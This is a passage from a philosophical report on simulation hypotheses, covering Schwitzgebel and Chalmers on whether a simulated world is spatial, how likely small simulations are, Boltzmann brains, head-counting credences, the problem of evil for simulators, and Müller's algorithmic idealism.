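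Schwitzgebel's reply also has a drawback. If being spatial always involves a tendency to affect minds like ours, then spatial properties depend on minds in every possible world, including an entirely material one. Even in a universe of the kind Newton described, with atoms at definite distances from one another in an infinite container, those distances would not be spatial independently of us. The first thesis would then be true whether or not we lived in Angel, so the example would not help support it. Schwitzgebel would still need Angel to show how the underlying reality could be immaterial and unknowable.

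Ney (2020), in *On Phenomenal Functionalism about the Properties of Virtual and Non-virtual Objects*, rejects the view that an object's properties depend on the sensory experiences such objects typically cause in normal perceivers under normal conditions, and criticises Chalmers for using it to argue that virtual things are real. Chalmers responds that she is largely attacking a simple version of functionalism that he doesn't hold, in which experience alone fixes what spatial words refer to. The view she attacks is closer to Schwitzgebel's first reply, though he claims only that experience is part of what makes something spatial.

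In *The Virtual as the Digital*, Chalmers answered Ney and Schwitzgebel together. He clarified and defended his spatial functionalism, focusing particularly on how space and consciousness are connected.

### Taking away the stable world

Schwitzgebel's second reply addresses functionalists who think the physical role is enough. Their objection assumes a large and stable world whose objects stay regularly related to one another whether or not anyone is looking. Schwitzgebel suggests changing Angel so that there is no such world. For example, Angel might fill in the river only when Kate or Peer turned that way, so that nothing in Angel would correspond to the river's width when neither was looking.

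The change would have to be extensive, however. Kate and Peer can time themselves crossing the bridge, compare results and try again the next day. If the results keep agreeing, Angel must be following some rule that ensures this, and a functionalist can say that the rule plays the role of distance. Without such a rule, the river might be wide in the morning and narrow in the afternoon, or it might seem constant only because Angel had altered their memories.

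The more reliable the sims' geography is, the better the case for calling Angel spatial. Schwitzgebel can weaken that case by making their geography less reliable, but then many of their ordinary beliefs are false. He admits that his reply "verges on being a skeptical possibility", depending on how much of Angel's structure changes. He doesn't see this as a reason to dismiss the possibility, since he thinks a simulated world might well be small or short-lived. But he has to give up the version of the story in which the sims are right about nearly everything in their world, though wrong about what underlies it.

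### The word "space" and knowledge of the base level

Part of this dispute is about words. Chalmers thinks that besides the functional concept of space, we have a primitive concept of "Edenic" space, the absolute container that perception seems to show us. He thinks nothing in the physical world fits this concept, and that its special qualities exist at best in the mind. Angel wouldn't be spatial in the Edenic sense, but neither is the world Einstein described. Chalmers also uses this concept to explain why people can imagine something that does everything space does yet isn't space. He says they are thinking of Edenic space, which he agrees is missing.

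Chalmers's position on Edenic space is very close to the first thesis of transcendental idealism, but Kant denied that space is an illusion, whereas Chalmers says that perception involves an illusion to the extent that it presents things as being in Edenic space. Chalmers and Schwitzgebel could still agree on every detail of Angel's memories and rules and disagree only about whether to call any of it spatial. Chalmers accepts that a word like "space" can express several concepts, and he thinks that what each concept helps us explain matters more than which one best fits ordinary usage.

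The two are also close on the second thesis. Chalmers has remarked that *The Matrix* illustrates "Kantian humility", the title of Langton's book on our ignorance of things in themselves. Even if functionalism is correct, Kate and Peer could know that something played the role of space without knowing that it consisted of remembered musical notes. So the structuralist objection threatens the first thesis but leaves the second largely intact. Angel would also remain a counterexample to materialism even if its thoughts had spatial properties.

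They differ more seriously over what we can learn about the base level from the order we find in space. If Chalmers is right, sims who work out the geometry of a stable world have learned that the underlying reality contains a structure that does what their geometry describes. Kant would have denied that they could know even that much about things in themselves. Schwitzgebel accepts that a "structured reality of some sort" lies behind our experiences, but he warns that its parts may not match anything we could discover, as with the scattered processes behind the treasure chest.

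Physics might let us learn about something that isn't in space, which Kant thought impossible. Physicists would do this if they used observations of objects in space to confirm a theory of quantum gravity with no space at its fundamental level. But Angel could be simulating that level too, and the physicists' observations would be the same.

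## How likely the possibility is, and what it does to everyday knowledge

In his book, Schwitzgebel says that transcendental idealism deserves a "non-trivial portion of our credence". By contrast, he sees no good reason to give even a 0.0001 per cent credence to the idea that aliens put his brain in a vat last night, because nothing else he believes supports it. He has four reasons for treating transcendental idealism differently.

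### The four reasons

One is that materialism has problems. It lacks an agreed definition, and many philosophers doubt that matter could ever explain consciousness. Schwitzgebel also thinks that every well-developed materialist theory has bizarre consequences. A chapter of the book argues that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious. He concludes that these problems count in favour of materialism's rivals.

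Transcendental idealism shares that benefit with other rivals to materialism, however. Dualists, who believe in both minds and matter, also deny that matter explains consciousness, and they can accept that space is exactly as it seems. Schwitzgebel also can't hold strangeness against materialism in particular, since he thinks every general theory of mind is strange. His argument makes materialism look less like the sensible default, but it gives no reason to prefer one alternative over another.

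Schwitzgebel also appeals to Bostrom's argument. If we should give some credence to being in a simulation, he sees "no particular reason" to assume that the base level is material, spatial or discoverable from inside. Godfrey-Smith points out, however, that simulation arguments are interesting because they use our own picture of the world to raise doubts about it. He thinks it is different if the discussion lapses into "Who knows? Something weird might be going on." The step from a simulation to a base level without space is partly that kind of speculation, because Bostrom's argument rests on physical computers and gives us no reason to expect souls that compute.

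Bostrom's argument can still help Schwitzgebel, because he needs only a small probability. Suppose someone has a 1 per cent credence that they are in a simulation and thinks there is a one-in-twenty chance (a figure invented for illustration) that its base level isn't spatial. Their credence that they are in a simulation with a non-spatial base is then 0.05 per cent, which is 500 times the figure that Schwitzgebel thinks is too high for being a brain in a vat.

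His third reason is that cosmology is unsettled. The Big Bang theory is the best we have, but cosmological theories have changed over the decades, and there is no consensus about what, if anything, caused the universe. We might be like fleas on a dog's back who watch a hair grow and think they have learned how the universe works. This is a good reason to doubt that we know what reality is ultimately like. It gives less support to the thesis about space, because most of what the fleas haven't seen is also in space, like the rest of the dog.

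Finally, what we know about external things depends on how they affect our senses, and things with very different hidden properties could affect our senses in the same way. Schwitzgebel doubts that we can settle what those properties are by preferring the simpler explanation or the one closer to common sense, though he gives such preferences some weight. In an experiment with Alan Tonnies Moore, he lost 17 of 20 games of speed chess and argued that the best explanation was that something existed beyond his own conscious mind. But he added that it could be material, divine or "an Angelic computer".

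Taken alone, the argument from the senses would support the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis equally well, since a vat could produce the same experiences. The argument shows that our evidence doesn't rule out transcendental idealism, but Schwitzgebel needs his other reasons to make that view more credible than the vat hypothesis. Together, the argument and those reasons justify a small credence in transcendental idealism, though they support the thesis about knowledge better than the thesis about space.

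### Toy simulations and random simulations

Bostrom and Chalmers both say that sims could be right about everyday things, but Schwitzgebel agrees only if the simulated world is large and stable. People in such a world can know that the punch at a party is sweet and that dawn will come soon. If a simulation will end before dawn, its inhabitants are wrong to think dawn is coming, whether or not simulated objects are real. Schwitzgebel describes two ways a simulation could be small or short-lived.

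In a toy simulation, the creators have modest aims, such as testing a hypothesis, entertaining themselves or impressing a potential mate. Large simulations may require a lot of resources, so the creators build only as much as they need. If we live in a toy simulation, our world might run for only two hours of our time, or it might contain only you in your room, with no Europe outside.

A random simulation has no creators. The base level consists of infinitely many randomly assembled computers, which together run every possible program infinitely often. Very few of these programs produce anyone who can wonder about the nature of reality, but anyone who does wonder must be in one of those few. Since nobody designed those programs to be stable, most may support a mind only briefly before falling into disorder.

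Schwitzgebel thinks transcendental idealists in general should share these worries. If matter is fundamental, he says, we seem likely to live in a large, lasting universe with fixed laws. If something unknown is fundamental, "The Divine might stumble over the power cord at any moment". The contrast is less sharp than he suggests, because physics has its own version of the random simulation.

### Boltzmann brains

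Some physical theories predict that, given endless time, particles will occasionally come together by chance to form a working brain, complete with false memories. These are called Boltzmann brains, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, who conjectured that our galaxy might have begun as a random fluctuation. Small fluctuations are far more likely than large ones, so Boltzmann brains could vastly outnumber people who evolved on planets, in which case most of those who expect to see tomorrow would be wrong.

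Chalmers follows the physicist Sean Carroll in holding that nobody can stably believe they are a Boltzmann brain. If I am one, I have never seen a telescope or read a real physics paper. I should then give up the physics that made me expect Boltzmann brains, which leaves me no reason to think I am one. Schwitzgebel didn't infer the random simulation from observations, so this reply doesn't apply to it, but it also starts with less evidence in its favour than Boltzmann brains have.

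Godfrey-Smith argues that if Carroll's reply works against Boltzmann brains, it also works against simulations. Anyone who suspects that they are in a simulation should also suspect that their memories are fabricated, along with their beliefs about computers and what simulators would want. His example is the film *Dark City*, whose characters regularly have their memories altered in something like an alien experiment. But he doesn't accept Carroll's reply, because if physics makes Boltzmann brains likely, many of them are going through the same reasoning and wrongly concluding that they are safe. So we can't simply return to our earlier confidence.

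Chalmers answers that memory and science remain good guides to the world in an ordinary simulation, as they would not for a Boltzmann brain, so the case for being in a simulation still holds. Godfrey-Smith replies by asking why we should trust memories controlled by "hidden agents with unknown motives".

Chalmers's answer is a good one for large simulations. But if the world began five minutes ago, the history of computing never happened, and anyone who came to believe this would lose Bostrom's grounds for taking simulations seriously. Small simulations might still be common, but we would have no good evidence about how common they were, which makes it hard to be confident that a simulation would be large.

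### The one-city simulation

Schwitzgebel and Chalmers debated this in a 2024 symposium on *Reality+* in the journal *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. In *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, Schwitzgebel (2024) argues that we shouldn't be very confident that, if we are in a simulation, it is large enough for most of our everyday beliefs to be true. People who say they know nothing about simulators can't consistently be confident of this. Discovering that one was a sim would also be a good occasion to reconsider the belief that billions of people exist, even if one had treated it as a fixed point that no argument could move.

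Much of the debate about the evidence concerned a simulation of a single city. The city has existed for a century and everyone in it is real, but nothing exists beyond its edge. Residents who leave stop existing, and return with false memories of having been elsewhere. All news from outside is fake.

In *Reality+*, Chalmers objected that simulating only a city is too complicated. Simulators can create a whole world by specifying a few laws and letting them run, whereas a city requires a lot of coordinated fakery. Schwitzgebel replied that a planet would probably cost more because it contains far more people and objects. Chalmers had already allowed that simulators might save money by faking the stars beyond the Solar System. Schwitzgebel argued that they could also fake what lies beyond the city limits, and that if anyone noticed an inconsistency, they could repair it and rewrite that person's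 memory.

Chalmers then asked where the false memories would come from. If only New York exists and he remembers a long video call yesterday with Schwitzgebel in California, something had to produce Schwitzgebel's side of the conversation, and a crude model would have been easy to detect. The same goes for everyone else New Yorkers remember talking to, and for anyone those people mention or bring onto the screen. The simulators would soon be simulating billions of people. They could use advanced language models instead, but Chalmers counts a convincing language model of a person as a kind of simulation too.

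Schwitzgebel accepts that "tiny" simulations avoid the problem, because someone who has just woken up and hasn't yet thought about their past needs few memories. But he finds it hard to see a natural stopping point between a simulation like that and one of most of the Earth.

This is a serious difficulty for the city, but the simulators still might not need a complete California. They might need to simulate Schwitzgebel in detail for only an hour, and they could invent most of the news without simulating anyone. New Yorkers would then have many false beliefs about California, even though some of its inhabitants had briefly existed.

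Chalmers also sets aside cases in which simulators directly alter people's memories or reasoning. He calls this mind control and says it raises a separate sceptical problem, which could arise without a simulation, though he concedes that code may be easier to manipulate than a brain. This classification doesn't matter to someone who wants to know how far to trust their memories. If simulators would probably use mind control, that should count towards the chance that a simulation is deceptive.

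### Counting heads

Chalmers has another argument for expecting a large simulation, based on how many people each simulation contains. Suppose a civilisation runs a million simulations of one person alone in a room and one simulation of a planet with a billion people. If I am equally likely to be any of these people, I am 1,000 times as likely to be on the planet as in a room.

More generally, let there be *n* small simulations for each large one, with *k* people in each small simulation and a billion in the large one. The fraction of people who live in small simulations is

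*nk* / (*nk* + 1,000,000,000).

This reaches one half when *nk* is a billion, so the break-even number depends heavily on the size of the small simulations. The following figures are this report's own calculations from the formula.

| Small simulation | People in each | Break-even number for each large simulation |
|---|---|---|
| One person in a room | 1 | 1,000,000,000 |
| The audience at a philosophy talk | 40 | 25,000,000 |
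| One city | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| A whole planet created last week | 1,000,000,000 | 1 |

Counting people is therefore a strong argument against our living in a simulation of one person in a room, but a much weaker one against our living in a simulation of a single city. Chalmers needs his argument about false memories to show that city-sized simulations are unlikely. Counting people doesn't help at all against a fully populated planet that began last week or will end tomorrow, which Schwitzgebel counts as small because it is small in time. Chalmers argues that a recent beginning is unlikely because the obvious way to produce the right fossils and records is to simulate the past. Schwitzgebel again replies that faking them might take fewer resources.

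The resources a simulation needs also affect the head count. Schwitzgebel observes that our own simulations are mostly small, and that our planet-sized ones, such as climate models, don't represent people individually. Chalmers responds that he has already accounted for resources by supposing that small simulations are far more numerous. He is right about the arithmetic, because resource needs can only change *n*. But they could push *n* above the break-even number, and if large simulations needed so many resources that nobody ever built one, everyone in a simulation would be in a small one.

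Schwitzgebel accepts that the head count should affect our credences, though he cites concerns raised by the philosophers Peter Lewis and Don Fallis. Reasoning about which person one might be is controversial, especially when the number of people is uncertain. Suppose the simulators are equally likely to run only the million rooms or to run both the rooms and the planet. If we keep those odds at fifty-fifty and count heads separately within each case, the chance of being in a room is about 50 per cent. If we also treat the case with more people as more probable, because there are more people in it whom we might be, the chance falls to about 0.2 per cent. Philosophers disagree about which method is right, so we can't draw a very confident conclusion from the head count unless we already know roughly how many simulations of each kind there are.

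### The credences and everyday decisions

Chalmers puts the probability that we are in a simulation at 25 per cent or more. (*The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* gives Bostrom's own figure as about 20 per cent.) If we are in one, Chalmers is inclined to think it is large, but he allows at least a one-in-ten chance that it is small. Schwitzgebel's credence in a simulation is 0.1 to 1 per cent. He suggests a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance that it would be small, with a question mark after each figure. The products in the table were calculated for this report and do not come from Chalmers or Schwitzgebel.

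| | Credence in a simulation | Chance that it would be small | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | at least about 25% | at least 10% | at least about 2.5% |
| Schwitzgebel, lowest figures | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| Schwitzgebel, highest figures | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |

Chalmers is more optimistic than Schwitzgebel about the size of a simulation, yet his figures imply a credence in a small one that is nearly three times Schwitzgebel's highest. They therefore give him more reason than Schwitzgebel to doubt that Europe exists. He doesn't claim to have refuted such limited doubts, and *Reality+* mainly argues against the view that we might be wrong about almost everything. None of these figures is specifically about a computer outside space.

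In his book, Schwitzgebel estimates the chance of being in a small or unstable simulation at about 0.1 per cent, give or take a factor of ten. Adding the chances that he is dreaming, is a Boltzmann brain or has overlooked some other possibility brings his total doubt to between 0.1 and 1 per cent.

He illustrates the effect with a choice he once faced between weeding his garden and reading Jorge Luis Borges. Reading was worth 2 at once and 1 later, while weeding was worth −1 at once and 4 later, so both came to 3. He then supposed a 1 per cent chance that the world was radically unlike what he thought, in which case the later benefits had only a 50 per cent chance of arriving. The values became

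- reading: 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × (2 + 0.5) = 2.995
- weeding: 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × (−1 + 2) = 2.980

Schwitzgebel read Borges, but the doubt could decide his choice only because the options were otherwise equal. For most choices, a difference of 0.015 would not affect the decision.

Godfrey-Smith thinks a 25 per cent credence in a simulation should matter more, particularly for decisions whose results we never see. Someone who took it seriously might wonder whether to give money to protect places they would never visit. The answer depends on how much of the 25 per cent is credence in small simulations, because the places would exist in a large one. Raising the 1 per cent in Schwitzgebel's example to 2.5 per cent increases the gap between reading and weeding to 0.0375, which is still small.

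Schwitzgebel found it harder to apply his doubts to other people. At the end of a philosophical conversation with his dying father, he told him there was about a 99.8 per cent chance that he, his father, existed, and he regretted saying it.

### Whether a simulation would be bad news

Chalmers argues that life in a large, stable simulation could be roughly as good as life outside one, since it would contain real relationships, decisions and achievements. Schwitzgebel disagrees and would rather live on "a large, stable rock". One reason is that the simulation might end. Another is that whoever runs it can pause, alter or delete our world, which he thinks is enough to make them a god in relation to us. This raises the traditional problem of evil. Either our simulator could not prevent the Holocaust or children's diseases, in which case the simulation is terribly designed, or they chose not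 to, which looks like cruelty or indifference. For Schwitzgebel, a simulation differs from an undesigned world as a child's murder differs from a child's death in an unforeseeable accident.

Chalmers replies that this objection applies to any creator, whether or not the creator uses a computer. He suspects that a creator of our world would be morally imperfect at best. But we already know how much suffering there is, and he isn't sure that learning of an imperfect creator would make things much worse for us. It might give us more reason to fear a sudden end, but also some hope of an afterlife.

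The moral complaint doesn't apply straightforwardly to Angel, which could run our world without knowing anyone was in it. It applies even less to the random simulation, which nobody designed. Schwitzgebel's worry about stability still applies to both, and the random simulation is the least dependable world he describes.

### Algorithmic idealism

The physicist Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, denies the common assumption in this debate that switching off the computer would end its inhabitants' experience. On his view, each of us is at any moment an abstract pattern of information, which he calls a self state. A self state isn't located in any particular world or computer, even if many of them contain a copy of it. What happens to you next depends on a law that applies directly to the pattern.

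In the simplest version of the theory, a self state is a string *x* of 0s and 1s, and the next moment adds one more digit, *b*. The chance that *b* comes next is **M**(*xb*) / **M**(*x*), where **M** of a string is the total weight of all the programs whose output begins with it. A program *L* digits long has a weight of 2^−*L*, so one that is ten digits shorter counts 1,024 times as much. In practice, this favours futures that continue the regularities in your present state.

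The number of copies therefore makes no difference. Müller concludes that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are, and he rejects the counting of observers behind Bostrom's argument. He also concludes that if someone shut down an isolated simulation, its inhabitants would carry on almost exactly as before, because the same regularities would still best predict what came next. He compares the simulation to a film, whose characters are not harmed if someone destroys the reel. He notes a similar idea in Egan's *Permutation City*.

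If Müller is right, the stumble over the power cord is much less frightening, but his conclusion depends entirely on his theory. In *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024, revised August 2026), Sienicki stresses that neither physics nor computer science implies the theory. He adds that even if the inhabitants' experience could continue in some form, ending a simulation might still be morally harmful. In *Realism about the external world* (McQueen and Müller, 2026), the philosopher Kelvin McQueen, who believes in a fundamental physical world, challenges the theory's coherence and its treatment of Boltzmann brains. Müller responds by developing the theory further, and the two leave readers to decide whether these developments succeed.
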